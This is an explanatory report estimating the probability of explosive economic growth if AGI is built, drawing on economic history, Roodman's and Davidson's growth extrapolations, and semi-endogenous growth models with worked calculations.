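# How likely is explosive economic growth if AGI is built? Setting a probability from economic history, growth models and objections

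## What is being estimated: explosive growth, AGI and a conditional probability

Explosive economic growth means that the world economy grows by 30% a year or more, about ten times the present rate. The world economy has never grown that fast, but some economists and forecasters expect it to if artificial intelligence (AI) becomes able to do nearly all the work people now do. Others expect such AI to add one or two percentage points to ordinary growth.

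Much of this dispute is about economics, but some of it arises because people are answering different questions. They use different thresholds for "explosive" growth and different definitions of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Some estimate the probability that AGI arrives and growth explodes, while others estimate the probability that growth explodes if AGI arrives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which briefly surveys the growth literature, calls the possible paths of output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive". A probability of explosive growth therefore means little unless its author defines both terms and says whether the estimate is conditional on AGI.

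### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It is the global counterpart of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes two equivalent ways to calculate it. One is to add up all the goods and services people buy in a year, weighting each by its value. The other is to multiply the world's population by average income. The totals roughly agree because money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income. GWP can double because there are twice as many people at the same income, because each person has twice as much, or because the same number of phones and laptops are worth twice as much to their buyers.

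Growth compounds, so a doubling time conveys a growth rate better than the percentage does. At a constant yearly rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

The 3% row is close to the world's average since 1900. Davidson illustrates the bottom row by speeding up history tenfold. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes; at ten times the pace, they would have needed seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost about $10,000 and ran for half an hour. By 2021 there were some 3.5 billion smartphone users, a change that would have taken four years at the faster pace. Growth at this rate involves putting inventions to use across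 the whole economy, which is much harder than making them.

### Where the line for "explosive" falls

Two definitions recur in the literature. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as annual GWP growth above 30%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as GWP exceeding 130% of its highest value in any previous year. Erdil and Besiroglu mean output as measured by statistical agencies that work at least as well as those of today's richest economies, for instance in counting new kinds of product and sampling often enough.

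The two definitions differ only after a crash in output. Suppose a war cuts world output from 100 to 70 and reconstruction brings it back to 100 the following year. Output has grown by 43%, which meets Davidson's definition if read literally. The rebound doesn't count under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition because output would have to pass 130.

Both leave much open, starting with the choice of 30%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a path on which output growth rises towards the rate at which the world accumulates computing power, historically 20–30% a year. A forecaster certain of that path would be nearly sure of growth above 15% but doubtful about growth above 30%. At 20% a year, the world economy would double in under four years, yet a forecast of "no explosive growth" would still be correct under the 30% threshold.

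The definitions also differ in how long the growth must last. Erdil and Besiroglu's needs only one year of very fast growth. In an appendix, Davidson uses a stricter test for his overall probability, which requires GWP per head to grow by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100. Suppose automation raises world output tenfold and growth then returns to normal. Economists call this one-time rise a level effect, and reserve "growth effect" for a lasting change in the rate. Spread evenly over eight years, the tenfold rise amounts to 33% a year, which passes the one-year test but doesn't last long enough to pass the ten-year test. Spread over twenty years, it amounts to 12% a year and fails both.

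The forecast also needs a deadline, which Davidson sets at 2100. Because his models suggest that growth could take a few decades to reach 30% even after machines can replace any worker, he provisionally requires the AI to exist by 2080, though he suspects that years would be enough. With a fixed date, the forecast would be false even if an AGI completed in 2095 set off a boom in 2110. A question that begins "if AGI is built" works better with a time limit that starts when AGI arrives, though the length of that limit still matters. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, with growth of 30% a year by the end of this decade, and one from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which full automation takes twenty years. A five-year limit would probably include Aschenbrenner's scenario but exclude a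 boom that began only after Korinek and Suh's automation was complete.

Rapid growth is easier to achieve in one country than worldwide. China's GDP grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, while world output grew far more slowly. Much of China's growth was catch-up growth, which comes from adopting technology and methods that richer countries already have. Davidson argues that one country removing the obstacles to growth would be enough for an explosion, but explosive growth in gross world product would come only after a delay. If a country with a fifth of world output began to grow by 40% a year while everyone else stayed at 3%, gross world product would at first grow by about 10%. World growth would take about eight years to pass 30%, as the fast country's share of output rose. If that country grew by exactly 30%, world growth would approach 30% but never reach it.

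### What the word AGI covers

AGI is AI that can do essentially all economically valuable tasks about as well as people. This definition leaves open whether "all tasks" includes physical work, and whether "can do" refers to a laboratory result or to a service that firms can buy.

The narrowest definition of AGI covers all cognitive work but no physical work. Davidson calls such a system a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any task a top-quality human worker could do remotely. It could write software or design a bridge, but not lay bricks. A broader definition adds robots. Davidson's simplified example is the "AI robot", a machine that replaces one human worker in any job and costs less. He doubts that AI without a body, even with human-level scientific skill, would be enough for explosive growth. However, he thinks virtual workers would probably develop the necessary robotics quickly,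 so in his own estimate he uses the virtual worker as a proxy for the AI that explosive growth requires.

Neither reading guarantees that anyone uses the machines. *The Economics of p(doom)* defines transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans "and thereby, if implemented, fully automate human labor". Full automation therefore depends on implementation as well as capability. The same paper notes that some prominent writers believe AGI already exists but has yet to transform the economy. For someone who agrees with them, the condition "if AGI is built" is already met, so conditioning on it adds no information about growth.

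Cost is a large part of implementation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that, at the hardware prices of the time, enough computing to match one human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker, cheap enough for explosive growth in a simple growth model. If the brain's computing needs were ten times higher than they estimated, explosive growth looked unlikely at those prices. They also estimated that all the computing hardware then in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. On those figures, even a program as able as any human would have added only modestly to the world's workforce.

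A company that builds houses illustrates how the question changes with the meaning of AGI. With cognitive AGI, the company gets its designs, permits and schedules almost free, but the number of houses it builds still depends on how many bricklayers it can hire. A forecaster who conditions on this kind of AGI has to judge whether capable robots will follow. If the condition already includes robots, the forecaster still has to consider that they may cost more than bricklayers or that the law may keep them off the site. If the condition is that cheap machines are in general use, the forecaster only has to judge whether an economy full of such companies can grow by 30% a year, given its need for land, materials and energy.

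Wording like this affects people's answers. In a survey Davidson cites, AI researchers gave an average probability of about 60% by 2080 when asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about 30% when asked about machines able to take over every occupation.

### Conditional credence

A credence is a subjective probability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly a person believes something. A conditional credence is how strongly they believe it on the assumption that something else is true. This report estimates the probability of explosive growth given that AGI is built, written P(growth | AGI). This probability doesn't measure how likely AGI is, so someone who thinks AGI is nearly impossible can still give it a high value.

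The probability that both things happen is the joint probability, and a simple identity connects the two:

P(growth and AGI) = P(AGI) × P(growth | AGI)

Suppose a forecaster, Anna, gives AGI a 50% chance of being built this century, and explosive growth a 40% chance if it is. Her probability that both happen is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so she tells a journalist that there is a 20% chance of AI causing explosive growth this century. The journalist writes that, according to Anna, AGI would have a 20% chance of causing explosive growth, which is half her actual conditional probability. A reader who shares her view of AGI and wants the chance of both happening would then multiply by 0.5 again and get 10% instead of 20%.

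A joint figure also hides where people disagree. Ben thinks AGI is almost certain (0.9) but doubts that it would do much for growth (0.22). His joint figure is also about 0.2, although he and Anna disagree about nearly everything. A person's conditional credence is their joint credence divided by their probability of AGI. Without that probability, we know only that the conditional credence is at least as high as the joint one.

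Erdil and Besiroglu seem to have mistaken an overall probability for a conditional one. They write that Davidson assigns 30% to explosive growth this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. In Davidson's appendix, about 30% is the overall probability, which already accounts for the chance that the AI never arrives, and the probability conditional on AI robots is about 60%. The mistake is understandable, since his main text also gives a conditional probability of "more than one third". Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate, about even odds, is for widespread automation and explosive growth together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports it as even odds of explosive growth caused by AI, without mentioning that the estimate also covers whether the automation happens.

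We can also apply the identity to the house-building example. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 that good robots follow cognitive AGI within the period, 0.8 that firms then deploy them cheaply and widely, and 0.6 that growth explodes if they do. Suppose also, for simplicity, that growth cannot explode otherwise. Her credence in explosive growth is then 60% given cheap machines in general use, 48% (0.8 × 0.6) given AGI with robots, and about 34% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) given cognitive AGI alone. If three surveys each used a different one of these conditions, her answers could be mistaken for a disagreement between forecasters, even though they are consistent.

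A conditional credence is also an average over the different ways the condition could come true. Erdil and Besiroglu put the halving time of hardware prices at roughly two and a half years, so computing would cost about a sixteenth as much after a decade at that pace. An AGI built later would then run on much cheaper hardware. Two people who agree on all the economics can therefore differ on P(growth | AGI) because they expect AGI at different dates.

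### Terms from growth theory

Most arguments for a high conditional credence depend on a few ideas from the economics of growth. An input to production is accumulable if its stock rises when people invest more output. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can build more of them. Human labour was accumulable for most of history, when more food meant more surviving children. This changed in the richer countries from about 1880, when families began to have fewer children as incomes rose. AI workers would make labour accumulable again, since a company can spend its revenue on more of them.

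Increasing returns exist when doubling a given set of inputs more than doubles output. Davidson explains why this is plausible once ideas count as an input. Copying every factory and every worker doubles output, because the new factories can use the existing designs, which don't wear out with more use. If the stock of useful ideas doubles too, each factory also becomes more productive, so output more than doubles.

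Growth can speed up by itself when the inputs with increasing returns can also be accumulated. Suppose doubling every input multiplies output by 2.2. If people invest a constant share of output, investment also becomes 2.2 times as large, while the stock of inputs has only doubled. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock then grows at 1.1 times its earlier rate, so the next doubling takes less time. Growth is called super-exponential when its percentage rate rises over time, rather than staying constant as in exponential growth.

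How far machines can replace people depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Davidson imagines a firm replacing its workers one at a time. If substitution is perfect, each replacement takes the same amount of machinery. If the elasticity is above 1 but finite, replacing the first worker might take one unit of machinery, the second two and the third three, so replacement gets harder but never becomes impossible. If the elasticity is below 1, people and machines complement each other, and the scarce one limits output. With a fixed number of workers, output then has a ceiling that adding machines cannot raise, much as a billion extra laptops add little once everyone who could use one has one.

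## Base rates from ten thousand years of economic growth

Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Over the past 10,000 years, however, the growth rate of gross world product has risen. According to Davidson, it took thousands of years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. Extending the 150-year trend gives growth close to today's in 2100, while extending the 10,000-year trend gives 30% a year within a few decades.

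Both trends are real, but they describe different things. The steady trend comes from frontier countries, which already use the best technology and cannot grow by copying others. The usual example is the United States, where income per person has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. The accelerating trend covers the whole world and includes population growth, which accounted for most economic growth until about 1800. A forecaster could use a base rate to choose between the trends, but would first have to decide which past cases are comparable, and the ancient data are poor.

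### Where the numbers come from

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, assembled a series of GWP estimates that runs to 2019. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per person, in 1990 dollars. The growth rates below are calculated from his figures.

| Period | GWP at the end (billion 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year |
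|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 2.0 | 0.005% |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 2.9 | 0.04% |
| 4000–2000 BCE | 11.7 | 0.07% |
| 2000 BCE–1 CE | 78 | 0.10% |
| 1–1000 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 397 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 741 | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 1,128 | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 2,767 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 16,009 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2000 | 36,806 | 3.1% |
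| 2000–2019 | 73,640 | 3.7% |

Growth passed 0.03% after 5000 BCE, 0.3% in the eighteenth century and 3% after 1950, so Davidson's summary fits the series. But the rise was uneven, because growth was slower in the first millennium CE than in any of the four millennia before it, and it peaked in the decades after the Second World War.

The early figures are rough. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence income. Maddison's estimates begin in 1 CE and have long gaps. Roodman fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population, so the early series is largely population multiplied by a nearly constant income. That assumption can make estimated income move in the wrong direction. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer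 people shared the land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400.

The population figures come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They wrote of their estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published estimates rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because researchers copied and adjusted each other's figures. Roodman takes his error margins from a database built for climate modelling: 100% either way for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000. Estimates sometimes disagree even on whether income rose or fell. Between 1 and 1000 CE, income per person falls slightly in Maddison's figures but rises by about a fifth under a method that the economist Brad DeLong used to extend the record backwards.

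### Counting years, doublings or regimes

If we treat the arrivals of farming and industry as the two occasions on which growth jumped to a new level, the estimated probability of another jump in the next 80 years depends almost entirely on the unit used to calculate the base rate.

Two jumps in 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, which gives a chance of about 1.3%. If the count starts two million years ago, when all humans lived by hunting and gathering, the chance falls below 0.01%.

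Roodman's series contains about 15.5 doublings of GWP, so the two jumps give a rate of 13% per doubling. At 3% growth, GWP doubles 3.4 times in 80 years, and the chance of at least one jump in that time is about 38%.

The last option is to count growth regimes. Hunting gave way to farming and farming to industry, and growth sped up both times. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a short record, gives (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) after *k* successes in *n* trials. With two successes in two trials, the chance that industry will also give way to a faster regime is 3/4, but this estimate doesn't cover when that would happen.

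Counting in doublings rather than years makes sense if the chance of a breakthrough depends on how much economic activity takes place. New methods come from people trying things, and far more people try far more things in a modern decade than in a Neolithic century, so a year in 5000 BCE should count for much less than a year now. But counting in doublings also strengthens the evidence for steady growth. The period since 1870, when frontier growth has been stable, makes up just over 1% of the years in Roodman's series but about six of its 15.5 doublings.

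All three counts assume that there were two distinct jumps in growth. The other way to read the record is that growth sped up gradually all along, and that farming and industry were parts of one continuous process.

### Smooth acceleration or a few steps

The economist Michael Kremer made the best-known case for smooth acceleration in a 1993 paper on population and technology since one million BCE. In his model, technology determines how many people the land can feed, and people invent technology. Because everyone can share an idea, a larger population improves technology faster, which allows the land to feed still more people. The population's growth rate therefore rises with its size. Kremer found this pattern in world population figures up to the middle of the twentieth century.

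He also had a test that didn't depend on guessing ancient growth rates. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the populations of five regions: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and small Flinders Island between Tasmania and the mainland. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had better technology when Europeans brought them back into contact after 1500, and they did. Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and farms. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, the Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

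A random ordering of five regions would match their order of size only once in 120 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But larger regions also have more species to domesticate and more kinds of climate, and five cases are too few to separate these advantages from the effect of population. The test also compares only the level of technology each region had reached by 1500, so it can't show whether growth sped up smoothly along the way. A larger population could have helped a region get further even if it didn't.

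In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fits two million years of world product with a sequence of "modes" (hunting, farming and industry), each growing at its own constant rate. In one version he adds the modes together, so a fast-growing mode can start out too small to notice and later overtake the slower one. In the other version the modes interact, and his estimates suggest that farming replaced hunting while industry complemented farming, which made the industrial revolution the smoother transition.

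Each of Hanson's modes multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He concludes that this pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. We can check the timing against Roodman's series, in which world product grew about 185-fold between 1700 and 2019. If the industrial mode ends after a 500-fold rise, 3% growth would reach that point about 34 years after 2019. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an earlier note, gives a slower doubling time of between one month and four years. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but below the 30% threshold. These forecasts rest on only two transitions, one of them known mostly from guesses about prehistoric population.

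Ben Garfinkel, whose 2020 critique Erdil and Besiroglu cite, doubts that growth accelerated smoothly before industrialisation. He reviewed several sets of estimates, including archaeological ones, and found that growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. He found little reliable evidence of a gradual rise before then, and he considered much of the ancient data too weak to show one.

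Roodman estimates that a doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by a little under half. In his own series, GWP was roughly 24 times as large in the first millennium CE as in the fourth millennium BCE, so growth should have been about six times as fast. Instead, it was about two-fifths slower than in the fourth millennium BCE. Between 1000 and 1500 it should have been eight times as fast as in that early period, but it was a little over twice as fast. The fall of Rome and repeated plagues could account for some of this shortfall, and errors in the data for the rest. But the same errors mean that a forecaster can't treat smooth acceleration before 1700 as established.

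A third group of economists disputes even the steady percentage growth of modern times. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and that these amounts stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that the same pattern fits professional forecasts. Constant gains shrink as a percentage of rising productivity, so growth would tend to slow between steps. This makes growth less likely to drift up to 30% without a new step, though three steps in under 300 years is far more frequent than two in 12,000.

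If growth was accelerating smoothly, a forecaster who expects AGI to cause explosive growth has to explain why the acceleration stopped and why AI would restart it. If growth rose in steps, AI has to be the next step, and we can't tell from the historical record whether it is.

### Roodman's fitted model

The most careful attempt to extrapolate the smooth reading is Roodman's. His equation for the growth rate of GWP, leaving out the technical form of the random part, is

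growth rate = *s* × *Y*<sup>*B*</sup> + δ + random shocks

where *Y* is the level of GWP, *s* reflects how much the world reinvests and how productively, and δ is a constant loss or gain, for example through knowledge that people forget. The exponent *B* matters most. If *B* is zero, growth doesn't depend on the size of the economy and GWP grows exponentially. If *B* is positive, a larger economy grows faster.

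Earlier researchers usually fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman instead uses the mathematics of randomly moving quantities, which is also used to price stock options. In his model, a shock affects everything that follows. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, for example, and so would a thousand-year delay in inventing the wheel. He then finds the parameter values that make each observation most probable given the one before it. His preferred version uses 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and gives the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest.

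He estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46. Plain exponential growth fits far worse. Because *B* is positive, GWP in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Starting from 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the smooth part of the equation, growth passes 30% a year about six years before that date, so the median for explosive growth is around 2041.

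The median date depends on which observations Roodman includes. Adding prehistoric estimates back to one million BCE, or using yearly data after 1950 instead of one figure per decade, produces medians between 2041 and 2073. Errors in the ancient data have less effect. When Roodman raises or lowers all the early figures by the full width of their error margins, the median stays between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction, so we can't use it to check whether growth really sped up between, say, 3000 BCE and 1000 CE.

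According to the fitted model, the probability that GWP never explodes is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. That number is not a reasonable credence, because it accounts for the randomness that the equation allows for but not for the chance that the equation is wrong, and there are good reasons to think that it is partly wrong.

Roodman found two of them himself by fitting the model only to the data before a given date and then checking its forecast for that date. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion piece, describes the results. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The industrial revolution was therefore a larger break than the earlier pattern suggested, which supports the step reading. Since 1990, four values in a row have been low relative to the forecast. Recent growth has been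 slower and steadier than the model predicts.

The fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year at the 2019 level of GWP, more than twice the actual rate, and this error accounts for much of the early forecast date. If growth instead starts at the actual 3% and *B* stays at 0.55, it would take about 54 years to reach 30%, which puts the date in the 2070s. The forecast date has also moved later as new data came in. Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019.

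An older forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of world population and calculated, probably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The curve had fitted the historical data well, but it broke down within a decade of publication because people began to have fewer children.

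Roodman doesn't take infinity literally either. He sees it as a sign that the equation stops being accurate at some point, and he reads the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory implies. That instability could push output up or down. When he added depletable natural resources to a related simulation, output took off and then collapsed to almost nothing.

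### Davidson's growth multiplier

Davidson built a simpler model that gives recent slow growth more influence. For each doubling of GWP in the historical series, he calculates a growth multiplier, which is the ratio of the growth rate to that of the previous doubling. To simulate the future, he randomly draws one of these past multipliers for each new doubling, with recent ones more likely to be drawn. Across many simulations, the median year in which growth reaches 30% is 2093. Growth reaches that rate by 2036 in 10% of simulations and never reaches it in 15%.

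The centre of this forecast is easy to reproduce by hand. In Roodman's series, the growth rate has risen about a hundredfold since the fifth millennium BCE while GWP doubled between 14 and 15 times, so the growth rate rose by 37% per doubling on average. If it starts at 3% and rises by a rounded 40% per doubling, it takes ln 10 / ln 1.4 = 6.8, or about seven, doublings to rise tenfold to 30%. If growth is constant within each doubling, the doubling takes roughly 69.3 years divided by the percentage growth rate.

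| Doubling | Growth during it | Years it takes | Years so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 23.1 | 23 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 16.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 11.8 | 51 |
| 4 | 8.2% | 8.4 | 60 |
| 5 | 11.5% | 6.0 | 66 |
| 6 | 16.1% | 4.3 | 70 |
| 7 | 22.6% | 3.1 | 73 |

After the seventh doubling, growth is 31.6%. Counting 73 years from 2020 gives 2093, the same year as Davidson's median. (With growth compounding once a year, the total is 76 years.)

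The first two doublings take more than half of the 73 years, so the date depends mostly on whether growth picks up soon. One extra doubling at 3% would delay it by 23 years. With a smaller multiplier, where the growth rate rises by only 20% per doubling, the same calculation gives about 126 years. If the rate rises by 60%, it gives about 56.

Recent history supports the lower figure or something below it. Starting from 1950, GWP doubled in about 15 years, then in 18, then in 21. The multipliers for those doublings were below 1, so growth was slowing. The 40% is an average over six thousand years, and a forecaster who applies it to the next doubling assumes the slowdown since the 1960s is temporary. Davidson's random draws weaken this assumption but don't remove it, because the older multipliers stay in the pool.

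### The chance of another bottleneck

Erdil and Besiroglu instead count how often acceleration has run into an obstacle. By their count, the growth rate rose by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, and met one bottleneck, when larger output stopped producing larger populations. Going from 3% to 30% growth would take one more order of magnitude.

They use a version of Laplace's rule for events that can happen anywhere along a continuous stretch. After one event in a stretch of length *T*, the probability of no event in a further stretch of length *t* is 1 / (1 + *t*/*T*). With *T* = 1.5 and *t* = 1,

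P(another bottleneck) = 1 − 1 / (1 + 1/1.5) = 1 − 0.6 = 40%.

A single case can't support a precise estimate, and two small changes would shift the result. The forecaster could measure the earlier acceleration as a rise from 0.03% to 3%, which is two orders of magnitude rather than 1.5. The forecaster could also count a second bottleneck, such as the long slowdown after 1 CE, which would make the probability of getting through both the square of the earlier figure.

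| Bottlenecks counted | Over 1 order of magnitude | Over 1.5 | Over 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| Two | 75% | 64% | 56% |

Even with the original inputs, 40% is an average over very different possibilities. If bottlenecks occur at random at a fixed but unknown rate, then after a single case the 90% range for the chance of meeting one in the next tenfold rise is about 3% to 86%. The calculation is a reason to avoid near-certainty, since this record makes it hard to conclude that acceleration never meets obstacles. It doesn't justify treating 40% as better supported than 20% or 60%.

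The calculation also assumes that AI would restart acceleration. The world economy is still in the bottleneck seen in the historical record, and the 40% covers new obstacles that might appear after AI removes it. The remaining 60% is therefore the probability of reaching 30% growth if AI restarts acceleration.

### The population feedback before and after 1880

The case for expecting a restart depends on why acceleration ended. Davidson argues that growth accelerated for most of history because more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In his account, this loop broke when family size began to fall in the richer countries around 1880, a change known as the demographic transition. Frontier growth levelled off soon afterwards. Family size later fell in the rest of the world too, and births per woman worldwide dropped from about five in the early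 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s.

If this is right, a single explanation covers the two trends that seemed to conflict, because growth accelerated while the loop was intact and became steady when it broke. Erdil and Besiroglu find that a semi-endogenous growth model, in which lasting growth needs a growing research effort, fits both periods reasonably well. The model also explains why long-run growth has never gone far above about 3% a year, since its output grows at close to the rate of population growth.

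Roodman raises a weak point in this explanation. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at nearly the same pace. If population drives ideas, income growth should have slowed. Davidson answers that the number of researchers kept growing exponentially even as population growth slowed, which made up for ideas becoming harder to find. This is plausible, but it means growth stayed steady because two opposing trends happened to cancel out for more than a century. Some economists give institutions such as secure property rights a larger role than the number of people. In their view, adding workers of any kind wouldn't by itself make growth accelerate again.

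The claim is that AGI would close the loop again, with AI workers in place of extra people. History can support this only indirectly, by showing that growth accelerated while the loop was working. That support is weak for anyone who shares Garfinkel's doubts about the period before 1700. Erdil and Besiroglu think the basic argument holds even if their account of the past is wrong, because it follows from how AI workers would add to production.

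A forecaster also has to convert the base rates in this section into probabilities conditional on AGI, because the models behind them don't include AI and so cover futures both with and without AGI. Suppose she accepts the 38% from counting doublings, treats a jump as explosive growth, and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in time. If she thinks explosive growth has only a 5% chance without AGI, her probability of explosive growth given AGI, *x*, has to satisfy 0.38 = 0.6*x* + 0.4 × 0.05, which gives *x* = 60%. If she raises that 5% to 25% because she thinks other causes could set off a jump, *x* falls to about 47%. For a given base rate, the less likely she thinks explosive growth is without AGI, the higher *x* has to be.

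The historical record is least useful for estimating how fast growth would accelerate. If AI restored the old feedback at the strength that Roodman estimates, growth would take about 54 years to rise from 3% to 30% a year. If AGI arrived in 2045, growth would reach 30% around 2099, barely within Davidson's deadline and far outside any limit of ten or twenty years. But the old feedback depended on people being born and growing up, and world population never grew much faster than 2% a year. Factories can expand the supply of computer chips far faster than that, so 54 years could be much too long.

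## What growth models predict when AI can replace workers

Growth models are equations that relate an economy's output to its workers, machines and technology, and describe how each of these changes over time. Most assume that the supply of workers depends on births. To study AGI, Davidson changed that assumption in a wide range of models so that firms could buy AI workers with their revenue, and found that the models typically predict explosive growth.

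The size and timing of the effect depend mainly on the returns to research and the cost of an AI worker. Both are uncertain enough that different plausible values would change the prediction.

### Research and increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu begin with a semi-endogenous model, in which research raises productivity but ideas get harder to find. Output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *A* is productivity and *K* is the stock of everything that investment can buy. Because AI can do any job in this model, *K* includes AI workers as well as machines. If *b* is 1, doubling *K* doubles output. If *b* is 0.5, doubling *K* raises output by about 41%.

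People invest one fixed share of output in *K* and another in research. With research spending *X*, productivity grows at the rate

growth of *A* = θ × *A*<sup>−φ</sup> × *X*<sup>λ</sup>

where θ is a constant. A high φ means that ideas quickly get harder to find as technology advances. A low λ means that extra spending buys little extra progress, perhaps because research teams duplicate each other's work. The ratio *r* = λ/φ measures the returns to research, and the condition for accelerating growth follows from it in four steps.

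1. Suppose output grows at a constant rate *g*. Research spending and *K* both depend on fixed shares of output, so they grow at *g* too.
2. Productivity growth is constant only if the rise in research spending exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens when *A* grows at *r* × *g*.
3. Output growth equals the growth of *A* plus *b* times the growth of *K*, which is (*r* + *b*) × *g*.
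4. If *r* + *b* is exactly 1, output keeps growing at *g*. If it is more than 1, output grows faster than *g*, which speeds up investment and raises growth again. If it is less than 1, growth dies away.

In a 2020 paper, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated *r* at about 0.32 for the American economy, so *b* has to exceed 0.68 for growth to speed up. Suppose *b* is 0.9 and the economy is growing by 3% a year. Research then adds 0.96 points of growth and investment in *K* adds 2.7, so growth rises to 3.66%.

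Without AI workers, *K* contains only machines and buildings, and *b* is about 0.3. The sum is then 0.62, so growth can't sustain itself without a growing population. AGI raises *b* to nearly 1 because investment can then buy labour too. Only an input that nobody can make more of, such as land, would hold *b* down, and it would have to account for about a third of production to bring *b* below 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu consider that unlikely, since published estimates of returns to scale are well above the threshold.

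If the condition is met, growth accelerates, but it may still take a very long time to reach 30%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's derivation, the growth rate eventually rises in proportion to *Y*<sup>*B*</sup>, where *B* = (*r* + *b* − 1) / (1/φ + *b*). The table applies this formula with *r* = 0.32 and assumes that doubling research spending doubles the pace of discovery (λ = 1).

| *b* | Rise in the growth rate per doubling of output | Years from 3% to 30% growth | Years from 10% to 30% growth |
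|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 124 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 16% | 141 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 280 | 62 |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 1,530 | 340 |

Even with *b* at 1, growth would take more than a century to accelerate from today's rate to an explosive one, about twice as long as with the feedback that Roodman estimated from history. The research feedback could therefore produce explosive growth by 2100 only if something else, such as a rapid increase in the number of AI workers, first raised growth to about 10%.

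### How firm the research estimate is

Bloom and his co-authors divided the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grows by 5% a year and productivity by 1.6%, the ratio, *r*, is 0.32. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) say this method is good only for rough estimates.

It is hard to decide which research to count. Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of light among their case studies, but electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they couldn't construct a series covering all the relevant research. Productivity is no easier to measure, because economists calculate it as the growth left over after they account for workers, education and capital. If some of that remainder came from moving people into jobs that suited them better, ideas contributed less and *r* is lower.

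Erdil and colleagues also note that measures of research effort often fail a basic test. If research drives productivity, adding a measure of research effort to the equation should make it fit the data better. In many practical cases no available measure improves the fit significantly, so the data can't rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. The cause is probably poor data rather than useless research, but the size of *r* remains poorly known.

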